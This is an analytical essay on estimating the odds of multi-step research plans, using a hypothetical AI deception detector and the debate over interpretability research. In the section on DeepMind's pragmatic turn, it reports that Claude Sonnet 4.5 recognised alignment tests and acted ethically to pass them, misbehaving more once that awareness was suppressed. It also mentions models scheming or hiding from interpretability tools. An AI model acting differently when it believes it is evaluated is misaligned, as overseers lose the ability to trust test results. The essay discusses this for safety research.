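Engineers use measures of "component importance" for this purpose. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* describes them as a coarse way to rank components by their influence on the reliability of the whole system. The best-known measure is named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum. Wolfram's software documentation for *BirnbaumImportance* defines it as the probability that the system works if a component is perfect, minus the probability that the system works if the component has failed.

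In a chain where every link is necessary, the second of those probabilities is zero, so the importance of a link is R, the product of the other links' probabilities. If the link's own probability is p, the chain probability is p × R, and adding 0.1 to p adds 0.1 × R to the chain probability. Since R equals the chain probability divided by p, it is largest for the link with the smallest p.

For the deception detector, the figures are as follows.

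| Link | Link probability | Product of the other five | Chain probability after adding 0.1 to this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding is real | 0.8 | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| It holds on frontier models | 0.6 | 5.6% | 3.9% |
| It works under deployment conditions | 0.5 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| A developer adopts it | 0.4 | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| It stays in use as models change | 0.7 | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| It prevents harm that other safeguards would have missed | 0.5 | 6.7% | 4.0% |

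The plan starts with a 3.4 per cent chance of success. Adding 0.1 to the probability of adoption, the weakest link, raises that chance twice as much as adding 0.1 to the first link. But fixing any single link can only do so much. The third column gives the plan's chance of success if that link were certain to hold, and even with guaranteed adoption, the detector would fail about 11 times in 12.

The advantage of the weakest link disappears if the planner compares proportional gains. Raising adoption from 0.4 to 0.5 and raising the first link from 0.8 to 1 are both gains of a quarter, and either one takes the chain to 4.2 per cent. Weak links do have more room to improve, since a link at 0.8 can gain at most a quarter, while a link at 0.4 could more than double.

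The effort each improvement takes can reverse the ranking. Suppose one more month of experiments would raise the first link by 0.1, while the same gain in adoption would take six months of engineering and persuasion. The experiments would add 0.42 percentage points per month and the adoption work 0.14, so the planner should start with the first link, even though it is the strongest in the plan. A manual from PTC, which makes engineering software, gives a mechanical example: slightly improving a turbine blade is likely to cost much more than improving an O-ring, a small rubber seal. It adds that improvements usually get more expensive as a part becomes more reliable, which tends to favour weak links again. It recommends treating importance measures as guides to where to look, not as fixed rules.

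Another reason not to follow the ranking mechanically is that the weakest link depends on how the planner divides up the plan. Splitting adoption into the two halves used earlier, at 0.8 and 0.5, leaves no link below 0.5 and three tied for weakest. If the planner instead merges "holds on frontier models" with "works under deployment conditions", the merged link is 0.3 and becomes the weakest in place of adoption. It is safer to compare actions than links, by estimating how much a month spent on each action would add to the chain probability.

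Birnbaum's measure also becomes ambiguous when links depend on each other. Miziuła and Navarro point out in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* that definitions of the measure which agree for independent components become different concepts for dependent ones. In the earlier example of 100 published findings, companies used 40, of which 30 had held up, so learning that a company uses a finding raises the chance that both links hold to 75 per cent. A law that forced companies to use all 100 would raise it only to 50 per cent, because half of the findings are false. A planner who wants to improve a link needs the second kind of number.

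Improving other links achieves nothing when one link is certain to fail. CEDIL's *Explaining what works* (2021), a guide to reviewing evidence on development programmes, describes a school feeding programme that runs as planned but has no effect on learning because the teachers are persistently absent. The guide calls absenteeism the "binding constraint", and the programme's designers have to address it or choose schools that don't have the problem.

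### The least tested link

The weakest link in a plan can also be the best understood. Suppose someone followed 100 working detectors and found that developers adopted 40 of them. Adoption, at 0.4, would have the lowest probability in the plan and the best evidence behind it. The least tested link might be the last one, preventing harm that other safeguards would have missed, if its 0.5 were a guess and anything from 0.1 to 0.9 was defensible.

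Further study of past adoption would barely change the 0.4 estimate, so the planner should try to make adoption more likely, perhaps by making the detector cheaper to run. The last link needs investigation, because the plan has a 0.7 per cent chance of success if that link's probability is 0.1 and a 6 per cent chance if it is 0.9.

The value of that investigation depends on whether its result could change a funding decision. A funder who supports plans with at least a 2 per cent chance of success would drop this one after learning that the last link has a probability of 0.1. A funder whose minimum is 0.5 per cent would support it either way, so the result would only make the forecast more accurate.

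*Nailing the basics*, a post by Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, recommends marking how confident a charity is in each step of its theory of change, ideally with a probability, and then measuring the most uncertain steps. This is sensible advice, but "uncertain" can mean either that a step's outcome is hard to predict or that more evidence might change its probability. Measurement helps only with the second kind of uncertainty. A fair coin toss is as uncertain as a yes-or-no event can be, yet no amount of measurement will move the probability of heads from 0.5.

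The post's example suggests that the least tested link may be missing from the diagram. A research organisation might begin with an implicit plan to review the literature, find useful insights and publish them. One young charity wrote out a fuller version, which made it easy to see that much depended on communicating the results to individuals and key organisations. Charity Entrepreneurship thinks even that version left out too much, because the organisations would still have to understand the evidence, value it, and use it to change something. A charity can't measure a step that nobody has written down, but reviews of past programmes can reveal such gaps. For example, CEDIL's guide reports that instructors at farmers' training schools often could not speak the local language.

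### Which test to run first

Suppose the detector team can run three tests before committing to the full project, and failing any one would end the project. The team could repeat the original experiment, try the detector on a frontier model, or ask developers whether they would use a working detector. The costs and probabilities here are again invented.

| Test | Cost in months | Probability of failure | Cost divided by probability of failure |
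|---|---|---|---|
| Ask developers | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Replicate the finding | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Transfer to a frontier model | 3 | 0.4 | 7.5 |

Testing costs least on average when the tests are run in increasing order of cost divided by probability of failure. A test goes early if it is cheap or likely to fail, because a failure saves the cost of the remaining tests. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, trace the rule to Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969), who found it independently in different contexts.

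The team always pays for its first test. It pays for the second only if the first succeeds, and for the third only if both succeed. Asking developers, then replicating, then testing transfer has an expected cost of

0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.86 months

The other orders cost more.

| Order | Expected cost in months |
|---|---|
| Ask, replicate, transfer | 1.86 |
| Ask, transfer, replicate | 1.94 |
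| Replicate, ask, transfer | 2.36 |
| Transfer, ask, replicate | 3.54 |
| Replicate, transfer, ask | 3.64 |
| Transfer, replicate, ask | 3.84 |

The chance of passing all three tests is 19 per cent whatever their order. Most research teams would probably follow the causal chain by default, replicating first, then testing transfer, then talking to developers. That order costs almost twice as much as the best one.

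To see why the rule works, take any two tests that are next to each other in the order. Call their costs c₁ and c₂ and their probabilities of failure q₁ and q₂. Running test 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − q₁) × c₂ on average, and running test 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − q₂) × c₁. The first total is smaller when

c₁ / q₁ < c₂ / q₂

Swapping the two doesn't affect the rest of the plan, because the chance of reaching the pair and the chance of getting past both stay the same. Any order that breaks the rule has two neighbouring tests the wrong way round, so the team can swap such pairs until the whole list follows the rule, and no swap will raise the expected cost.

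*Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay drawing on experience in machine learning and mathematics, applies the same reasoning to everyday research tasks. Its writer used to start with the easy parts of a project, and often reached the hard part only to find a fundamental obstacle that made the earlier work useless. But starting with the hardest part isn't always right either. In one example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The easy task should go first because its ratio of minutes to probability of failure is 300, compared with 400 for the hard task. If the hard task took only two hours, its ratio would fall to 200 and it should go first.

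These figures apply when a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a task. The essay also considers tasks that can fail at any moment, at a constant rate. A task that takes time t and succeeds with probability p has a failure rate of −log(p) / t, and the task with the highest rate should go first. The rate is about 0.0035 failures a minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the four-hour one, which narrowly reverses the order. When two tasks are this close, the order hardly matters, and few people can estimate the odds well enough to tell them apart.

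### When the ordering rule fails

The rule assumes that the test results are independent, that the team can run the tests in any order, and that a test always gives the right answer. Research often violates all three assumptions.

If a detector that works on one frontier model almost always works on another, passing on the first makes a test on the second much less likely to fail. The second test should then move down the order, although it looked just as useful at the start. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of two decades of work on these problems, describes the general case with dependent tests as "NP-complete", meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But six tests have only 720 possible orders, and a computer could compare them all almost immediately. The larger obstacle is that a research team lacks a good estimate of how the results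 depend on each other.

The 0.4 probability of adoption is conditional on a sound detector, so the team should ask developers whether they would adopt one with a stated accuracy and stated computing requirements. A developer asked about an unproven detector might say no only because it is unproven, and the team would then abandon a project that could have succeeded.

Some tests can't be run early. For example, nobody can observe whether a detector stays in use before a developer has started using it. If developers refused to discuss the detector until the team had replicated the finding, the best available order would take 2.36 months, or 3.64 months if they also wanted to see it work on a frontier model. Ünlüyurt reports that general constraints of this kind also make the problem NP-complete, although it remains easy under simple ones.

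A quick substitute can sometimes get around such a constraint. The essay on research as a decision process suggests building a prototype with a "cheating" version of a difficult component, such as one that looks at the test answers. The detector team could give a developer's engineers a mock detector that reads its verdicts from a prepared list. The engineers would learn whether the alerts fit into their work, months before a real detector existed. The essay also advises sampling a few thousand examples from a large dataset before spending weeks preparing all of it.

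Imperfect tests reduce the savings. Suppose 90 per cent of developers who would really adopt the detector say yes when asked, but so do 50 per cent of those who wouldn't. The chance of a yes is then

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

The test stops the project 34 per cent of the time instead of 60. It should still go first, with a ratio of about 1.5, but the three tests now take an expected 2.74 months instead of 1.86. A yes raises the probability of adoption only from 40 to 55 per cent, and a no lowers it to 12 per cent, so about one no in eight would end a project that a developer would have adopted.

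The rule also treats a failure as final. The essay warns against this in research, because a failed experiment may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. It recommends asking why the attempt failed, since the reason may rule out a whole family of approaches or suggest a way around the problem.

Running tests at the same time usually wastes effort, because the team runs tests that an earlier failure would have made unnecessary. Agnetis and colleagues prove that, in their model, the only reason to do so is a deadline. If the detector team replicated the finding while asking developers, and then tested transfer, it would finish within four months instead of four and a half, but the expected work would rise from 1.86 months to 2.46. That might be worthwhile if a developer were about to settle the design of its next model. Ünlüyurt's review also covers tests that share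 set-up work, which is another reason to run several together. For example, a team that has negotiated access to a frontier model for one experiment could use the same access to run three.

### Stopping early

By the same arithmetic, an unlikely plan takes less work on average than it appears to. Suppose the six links of the detector plan need 1, 3, 8, 12, 12 and 4 person-months, 40 in total, and work stops as soon as a link fails.

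| Link | Months of work | Chance of reaching it | Expected months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding is real | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| It holds on frontier models | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| It works under deployment conditions | 8 | 48% | 3.8 |
| A developer adopts it | 12 | 24% | 2.9 |
| It stays in use as models change | 12 | 9.6% | 1.2 |
| It prevents harm that other safeguards would have missed | 4 | 6.7% | 0.3 |
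| Total | 40 | | 11.5 |

A funder who paid for all 40 months even after a step had failed would pay for about 1,190 months of work per success, compared with about 340 for one who stopped at the first failure. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is 3.4 per cent either way.

This can change which plans deserve funding. If the funder thinks a success is worth 400 months of work, the plan's expected benefit is 0.034 × 400, or about 13 months. That doesn't justify committing 40 months at the outset, but it does justify starting, because the expected work is only 11.5 months. This holds even though the project will probably end in its first year. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models this possibility by letting a funder review a project at any time using the latest information.

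Good ordering and early stopping reinforce each other. If the team starts by spending half a month asking developers, and the developers' answer is reliable, the expected time for the whole plan falls from 11.5 months to 6. *Optimal Sequencing and Resource Allocation in Research and Development Projects* presents a model for choosing the order of a project's activities and its stopping time together, for the same reason.

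These savings depend on people stopping when a link fails. A three-year grant that covers salaries costs about the same whether or not the first experiment fails, unless the team can move to another project. The savings are also small when the doubtful links come late and nobody can test them early. If the first five links of the detector plan were certain and the last had a probability of 0.034, the plan would have the same chance of success, but it would take the full 40 months every time.

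### The Durham guide's rule

The methods so far have required numbers. *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025), a guide from Durham University, offers a method for people who don't have them. Anyone who must judge whether a policy will work in a particular place can use it to assess how much "warrant", or justification, the evidence gives for each step.

One example is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. In one step, shops raise their prices and customers buy fewer drinks as a result. If they are supposed to do so because the drinks are poorer value, they have to notice the higher price and mind it more than they enjoy the drink. If the price rise is supposed to remind them of a health warning, they have to connect it with the tax, remember the warning and care about their health. An earlier step partly failed when manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks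 and did not need to raise prices as much.

For each step, the evaluator collects evidence on eight kinds of fact, including whether the cause and effect occur, whether something else could explain the effect, whether its size and timing are right, and whether the necessary supporting conditions are in place. Proof that the cause never occurred is equally strong proof that the step failed, but proof that it occurred only weakly supports the step. The evaluator then rates the warrant for the step in words such as "weak" or "strong".

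According to the guide, a process has no more warrant than its least-warranted step. Strong warrant that one step will fail is strong warrant against the whole process, and strong warrant for every step is strong warrant that the process will succeed.

The table below compares these rules with multiplying the link probabilities and with taking the lowest one. The assumed threshold for a "strong" link is a probability of at least 0.9, which does not come from the guide.

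| Chain | Lowest link | Product | Verdict under the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three links at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | Strong |
| Six links at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | Strong |
| Ten links at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | Strong |
| Five links at 0.9 and one at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | No stronger than the link at 0.4 |

The probability that a whole chain holds is at most the probability of its weakest link. The two are equal only if every other link is certain to hold whenever the weakest one does. If every link is very strong and the chain is short, it is safe to treat the whole chain as well supported. This is wrong for long chains, and a policy that depends on ten well-supported steps can still be more likely to fail than succeed.

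The guide describes the overall assessment as a judgement of how likely the policy is to succeed, and that likelihood shrinks as steps accumulate, even if warrant is taken to measure the quality of the evidence and need not behave like a probability. Cartwright and colleagues use words because practitioners often have no good grounds for the numbers that formal methods need. That is a fair reason not to calculate a chain probability to two decimal places, but it doesn't justify giving ten strong steps the same verdict as three. An evaluator could allow for length without any numbers by demanding stronger evidence for each step of a longer chain.

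The choice of rule affects what people work on. Anyone who uses the lowest link's probability as the estimate for the whole plan will see no benefit in improving any other link. In the detector plan, raising the first link from 0.8 to 0.9 leaves the minimum at 0.4, although it increases the number of successes by an eighth.

The guide is more useful for estimating a single link than for combining several. It warns against treating a lack of evidence as evidence of failure, a mistake that would push estimates for the least tested links towards zero. *Causal Processes and Their Warrant* (Cartwright, Munro and Pemberton, 2026), the full-length book on the method, does count missing evidence against a link in some cases. When a child protection agency adopts a new way of working, the book advises evaluators to look for signs of it in the case records and to treat the absence of such signs as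 a possible break in the chain. This is compatible with the guide's warning because the evaluators have searched where evidence should be. If social workers were using the new approach, their records should show it, so a search that finds nothing counts against the step, whereas unchecked records are no evidence either way.

### Even quality and the O-ring model

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, is named after the booster rocket seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, making a product requires several tasks, and a mistake in any one can ruin the product. Expected output is therefore proportional to the workers' skill levels multiplied together, where skill can be read as the chance of doing a task without a mistake. This means that two mediocre workers can't replace one good one.

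In this model, a skilled worker contributes most alongside other skilled workers. Suppose two projects have two tasks each, and the four workers have success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Pairing the two best workers on one project and the other two on the second gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 expected successes, compared with 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 if each project gets one good and one poor worker. Kremer used this to explain why firms group people of similar skill, and why small differences in skill can produce large differences in output and wages.

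Within a single project, the same multiplication favors links of similar strength. If the probabilities of two links add up to 1.4, the chain is most likely to succeed when both are 0.7, which gives 0.49, compared with 0.45 for 0.9 and 0.5. A laboratory that runs excellent experiments but has nobody who can talk to developers might do better to move some effort from experiments to communication with developers.

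A research plan differs from Kremer's factory, though. The firm hires someone for every task, whereas a research team controls only the first few links and can't choose how competent or willing a developer will be. The advantage of even quality also assumes that a gain of 0.1 is equally hard to achieve at every link, which is rarely true. And quantity can sometimes make up for quality in research, because a team can repeat a failed experiment or take its method to a second company.

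Another difference is that a research team can cancel the later steps when an early one fails, which can make uneven quality preferable. In Kremer's basic model, the firm pays for every task even if one of them ruins the product. Suppose a research plan has two stages of ten months each, and the team stops if the first fails. If each stage has a 0.7 probability of success, the plan succeeds 49 per cent of the time and takes 17 months on average. If the probabilities are 0.5 for the first stage and 0.98 for the second, the plan succeeds equally often but takes an average of 15 months. With the weak stage second instead, the average is almost 20 months. Kremer similarly found that when goods are made in stages, the most skilled workers belong at the end, where a mistake destroys the most work.

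## Several routes to the same outcome

The deception detector has a 3.4 per cent chance of preventing harm if a developer has to run it on a public system. That figure covers one route. An outside auditor might also run the detector on a model before its release, or researchers might use it to check whether a new training method makes models more honest. The outcome then fails to happen only if every route fails:

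P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − P(every route fails)

When the routes are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of their separate probabilities of failure. Three independent routes at 20 per cent each therefore give

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488

or about 49 per cent. Without independence, the answer can be anywhere from 20 per cent, if the three always succeed or fail together, to 60 per cent, if no two ever succeed together.

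### Routes that need the same assumption

Suppose all three routes need one assumption, which has a 0.4 chance of being true. If it is true, each route succeeds half the time, independently of the others. Each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

0.4 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.35

Further routes hardly help, because none of them works when the assumption is false.

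| Number of routes, each at 20% | If independent | If all need the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

Positive dependence makes a single chain more likely to hold but a set of alternatives less likely to produce at least one success. If a plan needed all three of the same events to succeed, it would have a 0.8 per cent chance under independence and a 5 per cent chance under the shared assumption. The shared assumption makes successes more likely to occur together without raising the average number of successes. This helps a plan that needs all three but hurts a plan that needs only one, because any success after the first adds nothing.

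Routes can also share links. All three uses of the detector need the finding to be real (0.8) and to hold on frontier models (0.6). Suppose that, once both links hold, the developer route has a 7 per cent chance, as in the original chain, the auditor route 10 per cent and the training route 5 per cent, independently. The chance that at least one prevents harm is

0.8 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.93 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.098

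Treating the three routes as fully independent would give 10.2 per cent, so the error is small here. Routes this unlikely would rarely succeed together.

The extra routes do change which link is most worth improving. With one route, adding 0.1 to the adoption link helped most. With three, it adds only 0.7 percentage points, because two of the routes don't need a developer to adopt the detector. Adding 0.1 to the link for frontier models adds 1.6 points, because all three routes depend on it.

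### Lists that make success look likely

An advocate can make an outcome look likely by listing many routes to it, just as the multiple-stage fallacy makes an outcome look unlikely by listing many steps. Few readers would object to a 5 per cent estimate for any one route, but twenty independent routes at 5 per cent each give a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

That total can be far too high for at least three reasons. People don't like writing numbers below a few per cent, and if each route really has a 1 per cent chance, the total is 18 per cent. The list may repeat routes, and if the twenty entries describe only five distinct routes, the total is 23 per cent. All twenty may also depend on the same assumption, and if that assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being true, the total can't exceed 20 per cent.

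Some advocates say there are many ways to succeed without calculating the combined probability, which makes their claim harder to check. Readers can test each proposed route by asking how it could succeed if all the others had failed. If nobody can describe such a case, it isn't a separate route.

Still, listing the routes can correct an error. In Bar-Hillel's experiments, people undervalued the bet that paid out on at least one success in seven tries. A planner who thinks only of the main route may underestimate the chance of success for a similar reason.

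### Nineteen arguments for interpretability

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, has an unusually long list of proposed routes to impact. Much of the debate concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the mechanisms that produce a model's behaviour. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments he had heard for how this work might reduce existential risk. They included predicting what future systems will do, auditing models for deception, and helping developers to coordinate.

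Nanda warned that some of the 19 arguments overlapped substantially and that he hadn't thought hard about the categories, so their number is weak evidence of how many separate routes there are. A reader who gave each argument a 5 per cent chance of being right and assumed independence would get a 62 per cent chance that at least one was right, but Nanda's list can't support that figure.

In the comments on the longlist, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he thought the coordination route depended on several things all going right. This made him more enthusiastic about using interpretability during training, though he didn't think researchers had to choose between the two.

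Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, reviewed nearly the whole list and rejected most of it. He argued that interpretability had mostly explained behaviour after the fact and had done little to predict it, and that success might speed up AI capabilities as well as safety. His most general objection was that researchers should pursue each sub-objective directly instead of hoping that one field will serve them all. For example, interpretability as a way to catch deception should be compared with the best alternative way to catch it. Having nineteen routes to impact is a weaker argument for interpretability if another method is better on each one.

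A field with several routes to impact is hard to dismiss, because a critic has to show that every route is weak or that they all need something unlikely. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* makes a version of this point in reply to Segerie. It interprets his claim as saying that interpretability fails to make AI noticeably safer in the vast majority of possible futures, and replies that a better understanding of AI systems has many alternative routes to impact. The logic is fair, but the reply doesn't establish how likely any of those routes is to succeed.

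### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the decision. Progress towards that goal, including the team's own, had been disappointing, and the team found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that use tools and reason at length. It now picks a "North Star", which is an intermediate goal on the way to a good outcome from AGI, and then a "proxy task", which is a test on today's models that measures progress towards the North Star.

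The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 per cent of its existing alignment tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When researchers subtracted a "steering vector", a pattern in the model's activations associated with recognising a test, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Their best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so they didn't need a full account of the model.

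Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features, had taken far more effort and did no better on this task. The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on them, judging progress largely by how accurately they reconstructed the activations. It now regards that as a mistake, because nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be to make the tool useful. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

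The team has chosen research plans with fewer untested links. With a proxy task, they can learn within weeks that a method doesn't work, whereas a plan to understand the whole model might run for years before anyone could tell. But using a proxy adds a new link, between the proxy and the real goal, and that link can fail. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

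### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, soon defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself, not his team. He argues that full understanding could settle questions that a model's outputs leave open, such as whether the model is scheming. He also argues that it is more likely to stay useful as models change, because someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict which changes would break it.

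Gao disputes the claim that the ambitious programme lacks feedback. To test whether a proposed circuit (a small set of connected components) accounts for a behaviour, researchers can disable everything else in the model. In 2022, a well-known paper explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because his group trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. He also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

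He hopes to reach frontier models by a long route, in which a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small model from 2018, would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks researchers should make "big bets with big payoffs".

One critic replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. The critic added that if the goal is only a more reliable answer than simpler methods give, it's unclear why anyone should call the work ambitious. Another respondent defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited because developers who use a signal inside the model to correct its behaviour also reward the model for hiding that signal.

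### What the routes have in common

Both sides rely on some of the same assumptions. The table is a judgement based on how each side describes its work.

| Assumption | Routes that need it |
|---|---|
| A model's activity divides into a complete set of meaningful features | Checking every feature for danger, and some forms of full reverse-engineering |
| Findings about current models apply to later ones | Nearly all interpretability, and most other experimental safety research |
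| Models don't learn to hide from the tools | Monitoring, audits, and using the tools in training |
| Developers act on what the tools find | Every route that ends in a safer system |

The top row is the clearest case of several ambitious routes depending on one premise. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the plan to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe assumes a strong version of that premise, which is probably untrue. Pragmatic methods mostly avoid this assumption. For example, steering against test awareness requires only one useful direction, not a complete catalogue of features.

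The second assumption is much harder to avoid. The DeepMind team says that anyone who expects AGI to be very different from language models should be less excited about almost all empirical safety work. The team thinks dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones if they arrive soon. Gao hopes to rely less on this assumption by learning principles that still hold when model designs change, but he has to show that he can learn such principles from his small models.

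The overlap weakens the case for funding both programmes but does not remove it. Suppose the pragmatic programme has a 30 per cent chance of producing a large benefit and the ambitious one has a 10 per cent chance. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 37 per cent. If both need the same assumption to hold, with a 60 per cent chance that it does, and are otherwise independent, the chance is 35 per cent. Adding the ambitious programme to the pragmatic one then raises the chance of success by five percentage points instead of seven.

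The DeepMind team tries to limit its dependence on any one theory of impact by choosing what it calls robustly useful settings, meaning research areas that look valuable from several perspectives. This protects against one theory being wrong, but not against a false premise that all the perspectives share.

### The dispute in 2026

When several routes share an assumption, new evidence about it can change all their odds at once. A possible example came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. One much-cited neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both.

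He estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the two opposite directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He also suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety, because each explanation limits what the others could be. If so, the ambitious programme would be more likely to succeed. He calls the largest of these claims highly speculative, and a technical companion paper has not yet appeared.

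According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still mixed unrelated meanings. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the contribution is real but some of the excitement is excessive. He points out that the new 90 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with an earlier figure of about 2 per cent from a 2023 project at OpenAI. He also quotes an observer who counted Gao among the interpretability researchers with a lukewarm reaction, though this is only second-hand evidence of Gao's view.

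Even if Cammarata is right, he has removed only one of the obstacles the DeepMind team listed. Networks can still compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Models that reason at length and use tools are also still more complicated than a single pass through a network.

Other writing from 2026 rules out neither position. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams' feature maps of the same model disagreed, and that attempts to use such maps for practical tasks like lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions outside the field, a standard close to DeepMind's. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects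 to that kind of standard, arguing that interpretability researchers must do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then beat methods that don't require it, so work survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything.

A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, rates pragmatic work as short-term, easy to scale and moderately robust to a deceptive model. It rates ambitious work as long-term, hard to scale and highly robust. The high robustness rating describes what full understanding would offer if researchers achieved it, since the survey notes that current results come mainly from small, controlled settings. Barez and colleagues recommend neither approach for everyone and say that the two can be combined. They leave open how to divide resources between the two approaches.

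### Whether long chains deserve an extra discount

Gao's bet raises the question of whether any long chain should be discounted for its length. Multiplying the link probabilities already lowers the estimate with each added link, so a further discount would seem to count the same doubt twice. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of success may still be the best one available if success is worth enough.

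Suppose an ambitious plan has a 1 per cent chance of a benefit worth 1,000 units, and a modest plan has a 50 per cent chance of one worth 15. Their expected values are 10 and 7.5, so the ambitious plan ranks higher. But suppose the ambitious plan has six links and the modest plan three, and the planner has put every link probability a fifth too high. The corrected chances are about 0.33 per cent and 29 per cent. The expected values are then 3.3 and 4.3, so the same small error in each link has reversed the ranking.

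Nanda's view has moved toward the modest plan. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he described going from a low chance of an enormous benefit to a high chance of a medium-sized one.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a general account of this problem in a 2014 essay, *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking*. Sequence thinking means breaking a decision into key questions, taking a best guess at each, and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Multiplying link probabilities by a payoff is an example. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, the record of similar projects and expert opinion, and weighing their conclusions. The important difference is that cluster thinking limits the weight of an uncertain perspective, however extreme its conclusion. A shaky argument that one project is 100,000 times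 better than another counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times better.

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions, though he values sequence thinking for generating ideas and opening assumptions to challenge. One objection is that capping the influence of large numbers will sometimes mean rejecting the project that matters most. Cluster thinking also makes it hard for others to check the weights. Its perspectives can share assumptions just as routes can, since three colleagues who all trust the same paper do not provide three independent opinions.

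A simple statistical model gives part of the answer. Karnofsky had used similar reasoning in 2011 to argue against taking cost-effectiveness estimates literally. Suppose that projects of some type typically have a 1 per cent chance of success, and that about two-thirds of them lie within a factor of three of that. Suppose also that a planner's estimate for each link is typically wrong by a factor of 1.4, independently of the others. Measured as base-10 logarithms, these spreads are about 0.5 and 0.15. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves on that scale, the planner should move from the typical figure towards the calculated one by this fraction of the distance:

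0.5² / (0.5² + n × 0.15²)

where n is the number of links. The fraction is 0.79 for three links and 0.48 for twelve, because a longer chain contains more error.

| Calculated chain probability | Adjusted, 3 links | Adjusted, 12 links |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.33% |

The longer a chain is, the less weight its estimate should get relative to the record of similar projects. A surprisingly good estimate should therefore be lowered more when the chain is long, and a surprisingly bad one should be raised more, so length isn't in itself a reason for pessimism. The model doesn't cover errors that all point the same way, and it doesn't help when nobody knows how similar projects turned out.

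### Benefits that nobody planned

A list of routes includes only those someone has thought of. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to Segerie's critique, arguing that big breakthroughs open up possibilities people can hardly imagine beforehand. He repeated it in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where he asked readers to picture Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. He fears that reasoning from theories of impact steers people away from important science.

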